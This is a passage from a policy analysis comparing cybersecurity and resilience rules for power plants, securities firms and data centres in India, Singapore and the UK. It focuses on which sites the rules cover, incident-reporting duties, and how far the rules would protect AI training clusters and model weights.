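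The Central Electricity Authority (CEA), the government's technical body for electricity, issued cybersecurity guidelines for the whole power sector in 2021. In October 2025 it published draft regulations meant to provide a more detailed framework, according to Construction World's *Centre Strengthens Cybersecurity Framework Across India's Power Sector*.

The government published the final version of those regulations in the gazette on 31 July 2026, and the mandatory provisions take effect on 1 April 2027, according to SolarQuarter's *CEA Cyber Security Regulations 2026 Set New Power Sector Protection Standards* (2026). The draft covered every company that generates, transmits or distributes electricity, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *CEA Invites Public Comments on Draft Cybersecurity Regulations for the Power Sector* (2025). The final version covers generating companies, captive plants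 (which a business builds mainly for its own use) and energy storage systems only if they are 50 MW or larger, according to Renewable Watch's *CEA notifies CEA (Cyber Security in Power Sector) Regulations, 2026* (2026). The authority only encourages smaller ones to adopt basic controls.

The central technical duty is to separate the systems that run the plant from office computers and the internet. Where data has to cross between them, operators must use encryption and one-way gateways, according to Dey (2026) in *CEA Notifies Cybersecurity Norms for Power Plants, ESS of Over 50 MW*. Engineers can log in remotely to critical equipment only for emergency troubleshooting.

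Companies must also appoint a senior manager as chief information security officer for at least three years and staff a security team around the clock. They need an audit every year and cannot use the same firm for more than two years in a row. They must report most incidents to CSIRT-Power, the sector's incident-response team, within six hours. The limit for cyber sabotage of critical systems is 24 hours, which seems odd because sabotage is more serious. Dey describes the longer limit as applying to "confirmed" sabotage, so the extra time may be for establishing that the damage was deliberate.

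If the owner of an AI campus built a 60 MW captive power plant connected to the grid, the plant's control systems would have to comply with these regulations. That could complicate the design, because AI clusters change their power demand quickly and the owner might want software to coordinate the plant with the training run. A one-way gateway could send readings from the plant to the cluster's scheduler, but the scheduler could not send commands back. It is unclear whether the standby generators and batteries of a 200 MW campus would also count towards the 50 MW threshold. The regulations would protect the power supply and the computers connected to it, but not a properly isolated cluster.

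### Securities: heavier duties for larger firms

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the stock market, issued its Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience Framework on 20 August 2024. According to Mondaq's *Strengthening Cybersecurity and Resilience*, the framework sorts firms into five classes by measures such as number of clients, trading volume and assets under management. From top to bottom, the classes are market infrastructure institutions (such as stock exchanges), "qualified" firms, mid-size firms, small firms, and firms that certify their own compliance.

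The top two classes must measure their defences against a Cyber Capability Index. Small firms instead get help with monitoring their networks, which a broker with a dozen staff could hardly do overnight on its own. The two main stock exchanges run shared security operations centres for them, according to Rediff Money's *Sebi Launches New Cyber Security Framework for Regulated Entities*.

Firms must test their systems for vulnerabilities and have them audited. The National Stock Exchange (NSE) requires its brokers' audits to cover all critical systems and a 25% sample of the rest (*NSE's Cyber Security and Cyber Resilience Audit of Trading Members*). An AI model that executes trades would presumably count as critical, but one that drafts marketing emails might go unaudited for years, even though an intruder could use it to reach something more valuable.

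According to Chambers, SEBI also makes firms "solely accountable for all aspects related to third-party services", including confidentiality, availability and the security of their data and logs. A broker is therefore still accountable for a leak or an outage caused by its cloud provider.

| | Telecoms | Power | Securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Two sets of rules under the Telecommunications Act, 2023 | Regulations under section 177 of the Electricity Act, 2003 | SEBI circular of August 2024 |
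| Supervisor | Department of Telecommunications | CEA, with CSIRT-Power handling incidents | SEBI, with help from exchanges and depositories |
| Trigger | Being a telecoms company; stricter duties after designation | 50 MW for generation and storage | Being a SEBI-regulated firm; duties rise with its class |
| Incident clock | Six hours from awareness, or from occurrence on a designated network | Six hours, or 24 for sabotage of critical systems | Six hours from detection |
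| Sanction | Penalties under the Telecommunications Act | Fines under the Electricity Act for disobeying orders | Regulatory action by SEBI; depositories have their own penalties |

Parliament raised the fines under the Electricity Act with effect from 1 June 2026, according to SCC Online's *Electricity Act Amendments vide Jan Vishwas Amendment Act 2026*. In the securities market, the depositories that hold investors' shares electronically can also penalise the firms that use them. One depository, CDSL, updated its penalties for cyber incidents in March 2026, according to *CDSL circular on SOP for handling the Cyber incident* (secmarkupdates, 2026).

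### One incident, several reports

A broker that discovers a break-in has to tell SEBI and CERT-In within six hours. If it is also a CDSL participant, the depository's procedure sets the same deadline. The broker then has to include the incident in a quarterly return to the exchange. NSE's *Quarterly Cyber Incident reporting under Cyber Security & Cyber Resilience Framework* (2026) gives 15 July as the due date for the April to June 2026 return. From May 2027, the broker will also have to inform the Data Protection Board and the affected customers if the intruder took personal data. Chambers warns that companies need to coordinate these duties.

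The agencies use the information differently, but they do not need separate forms to do so. SEBI can warn other brokers, CERT-In can warn companies in every industry, and the board looks after the people whose data leaked. Most of the deadlines fall in the first few hours, when a small firm's only security engineer should be shutting out the intruder.

SEBI has eased the problem a little. Its August 2025 clarifications include principles for firms with more than one regulator, according to *Technical Clarifications to Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience Framework (CSCRF)* (2025). In August 2026 it adopted a common reporting format developed by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system (TaxGuru's *Alignment of SEBI's Cyber Incident Reporting Portal with FIRE format*). The format should make reports easier to compare, but it does not reduce the number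 of Indian agencies that ask for them. Outlook Money reports that the deadlines stayed the same.

### How well do the rules work?

There is little public evidence on whether any of these rules have prevented attacks. Counting incident reports would not settle the question, because firms with better detection report more. The clearest evidence is about how hard the rules are to adopt, even for securities firms with an experienced regulator and a long history of audits. SEBI planned to phase in its framework from January 2025, but NSE lists four rounds of clarifications and a set of frequently asked questions by the end of August 2025. SEBI also extended the compliance deadline on 30 June 2025, according to RegAlert's *Cybersecurity regulation in India*.

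Four years after the 2021 power-sector guidelines, a minister told parliament that the Central Electricity Authority (CEA) was finalising regulations to protect power systems, according to Rediff Money's *Cybersecurity for Power Systems* (2025). The government apparently did not think the guidelines were enough. KPMG's *What the CEA's 2026 cyber security regulations mean for the power sector* (2026) calls the resulting regulations a "watershed moment", but KPMG sells security services to the companies that must comply, and nobody can judge the regulations' effect before they apply.

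None of these rules was designed with AI in mind. *AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared laws in ten countries and found that telecoms rules paid little attention to AI, even though operators increasingly use it to run their networks. The lead author, Avinash Agarwal, works at India's telecoms department. The paper mainly covers models that become less accurate, make opaque decisions or treat people unfairly, so it does not show whether telecoms rules would protect a model from theft.

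### How the duties reach a landlord

Suppose a broker keeps its trading system in a rented data centre in Mumbai. SEBI does not supervise the landlord, but it will hold the broker accountable if the system fails or leaks data. The broker therefore has good reason to ask the landlord for generator tests, records of who entered the hall, access for its auditors, and a phone call soon after any break-in. If the landlord agrees to these terms and breaks them, the broker can sue for breach of contract.

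This can protect a site against more than hackers. The broker is accountable for any outage of its service, whatever the cause, so it should care about fire barriers and the distance to its backup site as well as passwords. The CERT-In Directions and the rules for protected systems give a landlord little reason to consider fire barriers or backup distance.

Banks are likely to make similar demands. The Reserve Bank of India has stressed closer oversight of cybersecurity risks from outside suppliers, according to Chambers, and the insurance regulator's guidelines also cover vendor management. If a telecoms company has part of its designated network in a rented hall, government inspectors must be able to enter, so the lease has to allow it.

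The power regulations go further and set requirements for suppliers. A cloud company that serves a large power plant must provide tested recovery plans, digitally signed software patches and a list of its software components, according to SolarQuarter. KPMG describes this as shared responsibility across the supply chain. Even so, the plant's owner would probably have to put the requirements in its contract to be sure the cloud company meets them.

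How much other tenants gain depends on what the regulated customer asks for. If a landlord adds fuel storage for a bank, an AI start-up in the same building also gets longer-lasting backup power, but it gains nothing from cameras and stronger locks around the bank's own servers. A small broker may have to accept a large cloud company's standard terms, in which case neither the broker nor the cloud company's other customers gain much.

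### Where the chain stops

A start-up that trains AI models could be the only tenant of a 30 MW site that takes its electricity from the grid. If the start-up has no bank, broker, insurer or telecoms company as a customer, none of the three sets of rules imposes security duties on its cluster, either directly or through a customer's contract. The landlord and the start-up still have to report cyber incidents to CERT-In and keep logs, and some of their routers will have passed a government test. Beyond that, the security of the model weights depends mostly on what the start-up chooses to pay for.

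Selling the finished model to a bank would only partly close the gap. The bank would want protection for the servers that answer its queries, since a leak could expose its customers and an outage could stop its work. The model may have been trained months earlier, on a cluster in another city and in a different landlord's building. The bank could still ask about that cluster, because tampering during training could have made the model unsafe to use.

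The bank has much less reason to worry about theft of the model's weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied them, the bank's service would keep working and its customers' data might be safe. The developer would suffer most of the commercial loss, and the public would face the risk of hostile actors using the model without restrictions. A bank negotiating a contract has little reason to pay for protection against either.

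## Singapore's licences for major data centres

In Singapore, the landlord of a 30 MW data centre will need a security licence even if its only tenant is an AI start-up. Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026 with the support of all MPs (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). The law selects data centres by size and cloud services by revenue, regardless of whether their customers include a bank or a broker. But the government mainly wanted to prevent outages, and the law does much less to stop the theft of model weights.

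### The outages behind the law

In October 2023 the cooling system failed at a Singapore data centre that two major banks used. Over more than 12 hours, 2.5 million payment and ATM transactions failed, as did over 810,000 attempts to reach the banks' online services. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) gave these figures in *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), which introduced the Bill. The ministry also cited a February 2023 power surge that tripped a data centre's cooling and interrupted cloud services to government bodies and others for several hours. In September 2024 a data centre fire affected cloud services that e-commerce and other digital platforms relied on.

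According to MDDI, none of these incidents involved a hacker. Singapore has had a Cybersecurity Act since 2018, but it targets hacking and is of little help with equipment failures such as a chiller stopping.

Singapore Law Watch, a legal news service, reported in February 2026 that Singapore regulated subsea cables and fibre networks but had only advisory standards for data centres and cloud providers. The oldest was a cloud security standard from 2013. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, added guidelines on resilience and security. *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m* (Lee, 2026) reports that these advised data centres to prepare for fires and floods and to guard against malware and supply-chain attacks. The guidelines also advised cloud providers to tighten control of administrators' accounts and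 keep audit logs.

Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state who took the Bill through Parliament, said that voluntary measures had raised standards but could not ensure consistent results across the industry. AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026) also reports that he argued many digital services depend on the same few providers, so one failure can spread quickly through the economy.

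However, the 2025 guidelines look more like a first draft of the licence rules than a failed alternative to them. There was little chance to test whether they would work without a law, since the government had first raised the idea of one in March 2024, almost a year before IMDA published them. The government now plans to use the guidelines as a starting point for the licence requirements.

### Which data centres and cloud services need a licence

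The security licence is for "major foundational digital infrastructure" (major FDI) services. MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) explains the draft Bill's two-part test for these services. The loss of the service must be likely to cause widespread disruption to businesses or organisations in Singapore, and the Bill's Schedule must list that kind of service. The Schedule contains the numerical criteria, so in practice it determines who needs a licence.

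A data centre qualifies if it has a critical IT load of at least 10 MW and serves outside customers. The definition covers colocation sites and cloud data centres, from which the operator sells its own cloud services, but excludes data centres that the operator uses only for internal purposes.

MDDI's consultation paper defines critical IT load as the maximum power the site is designed to supply to its computing and network equipment. AsiaOne describes it as the power the equipment uses during operation. A new 12 MW hall that is still half empty would need a licence under the ministry's definition but perhaps not under AsiaOne's. Companies asked how IMDA would determine the load, and MDDI promised to publish details before licensing begins.

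The law also covers cloud services directly, whatever the size of the data centres they run in. A provider needs a licence if its services earned an average of at least S$100 million (a little under US$80 million) a year from users in Singapore over the previous three years. Only infrastructure as a service (rented servers and storage) and platform as a service (rented tools for building and running software) count, not software as a service (finished applications that customers use over the internet). The government has not named the companies it expects to license, but Lee says that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are of this scale.

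About two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centres cross the thresholds. The country has a little over 1.6 GW of capacity, including 200 MW that the government awarded to four operators in August 2026, so the average site is roughly 20 MW, twice the threshold.

A separate licence covers energy use at data centres of 3 MW or more. A large colocation operator will need both licences, although IMDA is considering a single application form.

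| | Major FDI licence | Data centre licence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Security and resilience | Environmental sustainability |
| Data centres covered | 10 MW or more, serving outside customers | 3 MW or more |
| Cloud services covered | S$100 million a year from users in Singapore | None |
| Main duties | Physical security, cybersecurity, continuity and recovery plans, incident reports | Energy efficiency, with rules on IT equipment and water possible later |

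### What licensees have to do

Holders of the security licence must protect their service against intruders in the building as well as on the network. They must also have a plan for keeping essential operations going during a disruption and another for recovering afterwards. MDDI's list of risks includes technical faults, power and cooling problems, fires and "other physical or operational incidents". This list is much broader than India's rules for protected systems, which set no standard for generators or fire barriers. MDDI does not mention drones or missiles, but IMDA could require licence holders to shield or spread out cooling equipment as part of physical security.

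A landlord's recovery plan might have restored the cooling sooner in October 2023, but it could not have solved the whole problem. To keep running in the meantime, a bank has to move its own systems to another site, and the landlord does not control those systems.

Licensees must report cybersecurity incidents and service interruptions, so a chiller failure can be reportable even without a cyberattack. Companies asked IMDA to set clear severity thresholds and practical deadlines for reporting, but it has not yet set either. Tan said operators may in future also have to notify their users of cyber disruptions. That would help a developer whose cloud provider had gone offline, but it might not alert one whose model weights had been stolen, because a thief can copy them without disrupting the service.

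The published duties do not include a fixed schedule of audits. MDDI says it will accept existing audits and certifications as evidence of compliance where possible. This will save money for companies that already hold international certificates, but a certificate is useful only if it covers the risk in question. An audit of password controls, for example, is little evidence that the generators have a reliable fuel supply.

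The energy licence uses power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total power a data centre uses divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.3, a site with 10 MW of running equipment draws 13 MW, and the other 3 MW goes mostly to cooling. Singapore required new projects to achieve a PUE of 1.3 or lower after lifting a pause on new data centres in 2022, but it has not set the figure for the new licence. IMDA will have to consider the two licences together, because running a hall warmer usually saves energy but can leave less time before the servers overheat if the cooling fails.

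### How the two Acts divide the work

The Cybersecurity Act of 2018 gave the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) the lead in preventing and responding to cyber threats. The Act also aimed to protect critical information infrastructure, which a ministerial speech published by CSA (2024) describes as core computer systems whose disruption could affect Singapore's "national security and survival". A 2024 amendment added separate cybersecurity requirements for major foundational digital infrastructure (FDI) services, including those of large data centres and cloud providers.

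The new law extends coverage to risks other than hacking. It also changes definitions in both the 2018 Act and the 2024 amendment so that they match. The 2024 provisions on data centres were probably not yet in force, since a legislature seldom edits an amending law that has already taken full effect.

The laws still overlap, because the new licence covers cybersecurity and many licensees will also have duties under the Cybersecurity Act. Where the two sets of reporting requirements are similar, MDDI's solution is for the company to report only to IMDA, which passes the relevant information to CSA.

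If a data centre's chillers stop because a pump has worn out, the incident is a service disruption under the new law, and CSA has no obvious role. If a hacker has switched the pumps off, both laws may apply, but the operator should still need to send only one report. An Indian stockbroker hit by a similar attack would have to report it to SEBI and CERT-In separately within six hours.

### IMDA's powers, the fine and the start date

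IMDA can grant, renew, suspend or revoke a licence, and impose or change its conditions. It can also issue codes of practice, order a company to follow them and send officers to investigate. Tan described IMDA as a gatekeeper and a standards-setter, because it decides who may operate and can raise the requirements as risks change. It can raise them without asking Parliament to amend the law.

The maximum fine is S$1 million or 10% of the company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. A cloud provider that only just meets the revenue test could be fined up to about S$10 million, compared with a maximum of roughly US$100,000 for ignoring a CERT-In direction in India.

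Fines are probably a more credible threat than revoking a licence, because if IMDA closed a data centre that several banks relied on, it would cause the kind of outage the law is meant to prevent.

MDDI gave no start date when it introduced the Bill, and officials were still working out the detailed requirements when Parliament passed it. Once the law takes effect, existing operators will have six months to apply for a licence. Those that apply in time can keep operating until IMDA decides or they withdraw their application. Some companies thought six months was too short to work out whether they needed a licence and to change their contracts. MDDI replied that it would help them work this out before the law takes effect, and that it would consult separately on when they must meet the technical requirements.

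### Objections from industry and MPs

MDDI received 25 responses to its consultation in July 2026. Companies generally supported the aims but worried about being held responsible for things they could not control, such as their tenants' servers. The ministry agreed and said the requirements would not extend to customers' equipment beyond the operator's control. It also rewrote the definition of a data centre service to distinguish colocation from cloud sites, and intends to write a separate code of practice for each.

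The ministry conceded less on ownership. Under the Bill, licensees must report changes in ownership at a threshold of 5%. Several companies considered this too low because a passive investment fund with a small stake seldom influences daily operations. MDDI kept the threshold, noting that Singapore also uses it for finance, telecoms, electricity and gas, but promised simpler reporting for deals that do not affect control. The rule could also help security, since a hostile state might try to gain influence over a site by buying shares in its owner.

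Nineteen MPs spoke in a parliamentary debate that lasted about five hours. Sharael Taha and Saktiandi Supaat asked whether the requirements would drive investment to Singapore's regional rivals. Tan answered that a clear framework gives businesses certainty, and that other countries also have to respond to the growth of data centres. Thailand, one possible rival, froze approvals for new projects in 2026 while it developed national standards.

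His answer is only partly convincing. Investors now know that a 10 MW colocation site will need a licence, but they do not know the efficiency target or the reporting deadline. MDDI's promises to consult and to allow enough time may reassure them, but companies cannot calculate the cost of meeting the codes until IMDA publishes them.

The MPs Neo Kok Beng and Shawn Loh asked whether the government would help pay to upgrade old data centres, where replacing the cooling without interrupting customers can be especially difficult. According to CNA's *Dennis Tan on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), another MP, Dennis Tan, asked about exemptions for government agencies. A broad exemption would be a serious gap, because government data centres can fail too, as the one in Daejeon did.

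### AI training sites and model weights

MDDI's explanation of the Bill repeatedly describes AI as a source of demand for power, land and computing capacity. It sets out no separate security requirements for AI training sites or model weights. Whether the general duties help a developer depends mainly on who owns the building and the servers.

| Where the developer trains its model | Who needs the security licence | What the duties would protect |
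|---|---|---|
| Its own 100 MW data centre, used for nothing else | Nobody | Nothing, though the energy licence would apply |
| Its own servers in a rented 30 MW colocation site | The landlord | The building, power and cooling, but not the developer's servers |
| Rented servers in a 30 MW cloud data centre | The cloud provider | The building and the provider's own systems |
| Rented servers in a 5 MW cloud data centre | The cloud provider, if it meets the revenue test | The provider's cloud service |

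Even the largest private training site could therefore operate without a security licence, while a much smaller commercial data centre would need one. This follows from the law's purpose, because an outage at a private cluster mainly harms its owner. But stolen model weights can do the same harm whether or not the data centre had outside customers.

It is less clear how the rules apply if the developer starts selling access to the finished model from the same building. A chatbot on a website looks like software as a service, which the revenue test excludes. Other companies might also build their own products on the model, which looks more like a platform. IMDA will have to decide which description fits, and whether selling access makes the building a cloud data centre.

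The revenue test could also miss a company that rents AI chips mostly to foreign developers, because it counts only income from users in Singapore. If that company ran its own 10 MW cloud data centre there, it would presumably still need a licence for the site. If it rented space in several colocation buildings instead, it might not need a licence, and its landlords' licences would not cover its servers.

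Even a licensed cloud provider has a duty to secure the service as a whole. A good code of practice would make it harder for an intruder to reach any customer's files, including model weights. It would be less likely to require measures that matter particularly for weights, such as limiting how fast data can leave the cluster or requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights.

Singapore has another way to ask for such measures. Because land and power are scarce, the government makes companies compete for new data centre capacity. The new law allows IMDA to enforce the winners' strategic, economic and green energy commitments as licence conditions. A future competition might favour an applicant that promised strong protection for model weights, and the government could argue that this was a "strategic" commitment. However, these conditions will generally not apply to existing data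 centres.

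## The United Kingdom's plan to regulate data centres as an essential service

In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, but this gave their operators no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which the government introduced on 12 November 2025, would impose such duties by making larger data centres an "essential service" with a regulator and security requirements. As of 5 December 2026, the Bill was still not law because the two Houses of Parliament had not agreed on the final text.

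Singapore's security licence leaves out data centres that a company uses only for itself. The British Bill would cover them from 10 MW upwards, so it would reach a large private training cluster. But it would protect the building and its power supply more than the model weights.

### A status without duties

According to the British government's factsheet *Data centres* (2026), the 2024 decision gave data centres the same status as water, energy and emergency services, but there are still no minimum requirements for their cybersecurity or resilience. The British status is closer in legal effect to an Indian minister's talk of "strategic national infrastructure" than to a protected-system notice under section 70.

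As in Singapore, the government mainly cites outages to justify adding duties. In July 2022 two data centres serving a National Health Service (NHS) trust failed during a heatwave. Most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down, and the trust had to spend an unplanned £1.4 million on technology. The market is also concentrated, with ten operators earning 80% of revenue and controlling two-thirds of live capacity.

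The UK, like India, has yet to build most of the data centre capacity it expects to need. Clark (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *Data centres*, reports that the country has about 2 GW of capacity and that the government estimates it will need around 6 GW by 2030. The government has chosen five "AI Growth Zones", each able to support data centres of more than 500 MW.

### Which data centres the Bill covers

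The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, as introduced, amends the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which already impose security duties on sectors such as energy, health and transport. It adds data centres to these sectors and sets two capacity thresholds. The rules apply from 1 MW if a data centre serves other organisations, and from 10 MW if a company runs it solely to provide IT services for its own business.

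A bank with a 5 MW data centre used "solely" for its own business would be outside the rules. If it rented a spare room to another company, the 1 MW threshold would apply and the whole site would be covered. It is less clear whether the rules would cover an AI developer that uses its own 5 MW site to answer questions from paying customers. The developer could argue that this is its own business, but Ofcom, the communications regulator, might reply that the site now serves other people.

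The Bill measures a site by its "rated IT load", the maximum power available to the computing equipment. The factsheet describes this as the power supplied to installed equipment in normal operation, which could be much lower in a half-empty hall. The Bill's definition will apply if Parliament passes it. A group of buildings can also count as a single data centre, so an operator could not easily avoid the rules by dividing a campus into 0.9 MW blocks.

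The plan also covers government data centres, with exceptions for the intelligence agencies and for commercial services that handle "secret" or "top secret" material for the government. Cloud providers have separate duties under the NIS Regulations unless they are small, and their regulator is the Information Commission, which also regulates data protection. A cloud company that owns a 30 MW site would therefore deal with two regulators.

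### What operators would have to do

An operator would have three months to register after coming under the rules. It would give its name, address, contact details and directors' names. For a company, the address would be its registered or principal office. Ofcom would not learn from these details where the data centres are, or which hospitals and banks depend on them. RUSI's analysts saw filling that gap as a priority for governments after the Gulf strikes. Ofcom could do so by demanding more information, and ministers could expand the details required for registration through secondary legislation, the detailed rules they make under an Act.

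Under the broad security duty, operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the computer systems their service relies on, and to limit the effect of incidents so that the service continues. Ofcom can therefore expect more of a 100 MW campus than of a 1 MW hall, but the duty does not specify how many days of generator fuel an operator must keep. The government plans to add detail through secondary legislation and a code of practice. The factsheet mentions physical as well as cyber resilience.

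Operators would have to send Ofcom a brief first report within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a full report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. India's six-hour limit is stricter, but CERT-In's list of reportable incidents mostly leaves out failures not caused by hackers. The British definition includes any incident with a significant effect on the continuity of the data centre's service, so an overheated server hall would normally count.

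The reporting duty also covers incidents that "could have had" such an effect. If engineers restarted the cooling minutes before the servers would have shut down, the operator might still have to report it. Baroness Neville-Jones, a member of the House of Lords, proposed deleting those words, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Her amendment would reduce operators' paperwork, but near misses are among the best warnings for a regulator, and the Bill already limits reports to significant incidents. The government has left the test of significance to secondary legislation.

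Operators would also have to notify customers who have probably been harmed by an incident. No regulated organisation has to do this today, according to the UK government's *Incident reporting*, another factsheet on the Bill. India's CERT-In Directions don't require it either. The British duty would help, but the notice might come too late. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the duty applies after the provider has submitted its full report, which may be three days after discovery. Baroness Harding proposed a limit of 24 hours from awareness, but even that would be a long time for a developer's stolen passwords to keep working.

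Ofcom could inspect sites, interview staff, order interim security measures and impose fines, including daily fines while a breach continues. Daily fines suit problems such as a missing fire barrier, because each day of delay costs the operator more money. India imposes only a single small penalty for neglecting a protected system. Baroness Morgan and Baroness Kidron also wanted regulators to be able to fine senior executives personally if their neglect had led to a breach, according to the UK Parliament's list of amendments of 21 August 2026.

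### A hospital's data centre and a training site

Whether the UK's plan covers a data centre depends on its size and, to a lesser extent, on who runs it. A 0.8 MW data centre that holds patient records and runs clinical systems for several hospitals could therefore be treated differently from a 100 MW site that only trains AI models.

| Site | Threshold | Covered automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 MW, run by a landlord for several hospitals | 1 MW | No |
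| 0.8 MW, run by an NHS trust for itself | 10 MW | No, though the trust may have duties as a health provider |
| 100 MW, rented to an AI developer | 1 MW | Yes, and the landlord has the duties |
| 100 MW, owned by the developer for its own use | 10 MW | Yes, and the developer has the duties |

The Bill automatically regulates the training site but not the hospital site. Yet if the hospital site failed, doctors could lose access to scans and test results within minutes, whereas the developer could restart from its last saved copy if the training site failed.

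The two NHS data centres that failed in 2022, which the government uses as an example, might not have been covered. If the trust ran them solely for itself, each would have needed a load of at least 10 MW to be covered, which is a lot of computing for three hospitals.

The small site could still come under the rules in other ways. The NIS Regulations already let a regulator designate an individual operator that falls below a threshold, and the Bill applies this power to data centres. A regulator could also name the landlord as a "critical supplier" to the hospitals. To do so, it would have to conclude that an incident at the site could disrupt an essential service enough to significantly affect the economy or daily life in at least part of the country. It would also have to consider whether the hospitals could find another supplier and whether their own duties already dealt with the risk.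 The landlord could object before the regulator decided.

Lord Ravensdale proposed narrowing that second route, so that a regulator could not name a supplier solely because it served one essential operator. He wanted to reserve the status for suppliers whose failure could spread across several sectors. This would keep the list short but could exclude a landlord that served only one hospital trust, even if the trust depended heavily on it.

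By contrast, under Baroness Kidron's amendment, a data centre of any size would meet the threshold if Ofcom considered that an incident there would probably have a significant impact on the economy or society. Ofcom would look particularly at the site's customers and its connections to essential services, so the hospital site would be an obvious candidate.

Her amendment overlaps with the existing power to designate small operators, so it might mainly guide Ofcom on what to look for. It would not solve the harder problem of finding these sites, since data centres below the threshold do not have to register and Ofcom may not know that they exist. The hospitals know which data centres they use, so their regulator could ask them and pass on the answers. Peers defeated the government twice on the Bill in October, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states,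 peers warn* (Martin, 2026), but both defeats were on other subjects.

### What megawatts leave out

With a capacity threshold, an operator can tell from its electrical design whether the rules will apply before it builds, without waiting for an official to assess how important its customers are. Capacity is also a fair guide to how many customers an outage at a shared data centre would affect.

A data centre's rated load is a poor guide to how much each of its users would suffer in an outage, because it does not account for whether the work is urgent or whether another site can take over. Two 0.8 MW data centres in different cities that back each other up would normally count as two small sites, even if all of a region's hospitals relied on the pair.

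A data centre's size is also a poor guide to what a thief could take. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 10 kW, so 0.8 MW could power around 600 chips. That is far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time, but enough to store its weights and run it for many users. Newer chips do more work for each unit of power, so a fixed threshold will exempt increasingly capable sites. The government says it can adjust the scope as technology changes.

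Even at the 100 MW site, the duties may not cover the model weights. The Bill defines a data centre service as providing a building that houses IT equipment, together with its power, cooling, security and resilience systems. The operator must protect the systems this service relies on, which clearly include locks, cameras and cooling controls. The training cluster looks more like the equipment housed in the building, even when one company owns both the cluster and the building.

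Ofcom could therefore require strong defences against someone walking in and removing a drive. It would have a weaker basis for telling the developer how to control copying of the weights over the network. The code of practice might extend the duty to cover such copying, but the government has justified the Bill by the need to keep services running. A developer that rents its chips would benefit more from the cloud provider's separate duty to secure its own systems.

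### National security directions and risky suppliers

The Bill also lets the government give directions to regulated operators when a threat to computer systems puts national security at risk. If the intelligence agencies found that a hostile state had access to a training site's cooling controls, for example, a minister might order the operator to disconnect them. India's NCIIPC can also give directions, but only to protect CII, which would probably not include an ordinary training run. In Britain, the government could give directions to the operator of the 100 MW site because of the site's size alone, but to the operator of the 0.8 MW hospital site only if a regulator had designated the site or the operator was regulated on other grounds.

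In August 2026 the government proposed extending these powers to technology suppliers. It argued that suppliers with links to hostile states pose a "growing and serious" threat (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). Ministers could ban essential services from using or installing a product, or order them to remove, disable or modify one they already have. They could also require operators to refer certain transactions with suppliers for review (Howse, 2026, *UK essential-services providers face tech supplier curbs under cyber bill tweaks*).

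These powers could matter a great deal to AI infrastructure, which depends on imported chips, network switches and power equipment. A compromised switch could let an attacker into the cluster even if the operator had a strong password policy. But replacing thousands of switches could stop a training run for weeks, so an order to replace them would be much less disruptive before a site opens.

The government did not want a wider commitment to domestic technology. In June 2026, MPs voted 255 to 77 against a proposal for a national strategy on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

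### The amendments on AI

On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment intended to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as targeting "AI-enabled" risks, which suggests attacks carried out with AI more than attacks on AI developers. The government plans to consult industry and set the details in secondary legislation, so developers do not yet know whether the amendment would cover the theft of a model's weights with a stolen password, which requires no AI.

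The same package would limit international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. India is not included, so if British officials learned of an attack method that also threatened clusters in Mumbai, they would apparently need another channel to warn CERT-In.

A less prominent government amendment may do more to cover model weights. The original Bill required cloud providers, when deciding whether an incident was significant, to consider whether it had compromised data relating to the service's users. The government proposed removing the reference to users, so that any data relating to the service would count. A customer's weights might have qualified under either wording. The change matters more for the provider's own weights, which relate to its service but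 not to its users. Providers would still consider other factors, such as how many people the incident affected.

Peers also tried to bring AI companies into the Bill directly. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services it regulates, mainly to find out whether the government thought the Bill already covered AI. The change would have applied to AI developers regardless of which data centre housed their models.

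The same two peers proposed a "last-resort" power to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems during an AI emergency. Operators would have had to install equipment to carry out such an order and practise using it. The power was meant to protect the public from AI, but it would have created a new security problem for the data centres, because a hacker who could imitate the government's order might be able to switch off a large part of the country's computing. Ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

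### Criticism of the Bill's scope

In a report published on 16 November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee said the Bill "would provide useful baseline requirements" but that "its scope is limited". It urged ministers to widen cybersecurity regulation and give regulators enough resources to enforce it. The committee also said the government "appears complacent" about threats from states such as Russia, China and Iran. Martin notes that many observers had also objected to the Bill leaving out most of the public sector.

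The Cabinet Office promised to review the committee's report carefully. It agreed that society needed to become more resilient and said this was "exactly what this government is doing", but it did not answer the complaint about scope. A minister gave a fuller defence in a parliamentary debate on the Bill, reproduced by Westminster Brief, saying "We regulate only where we must". On this view, the NIS Regulations are useful because they apply to a short list of services that the country cannot do without.

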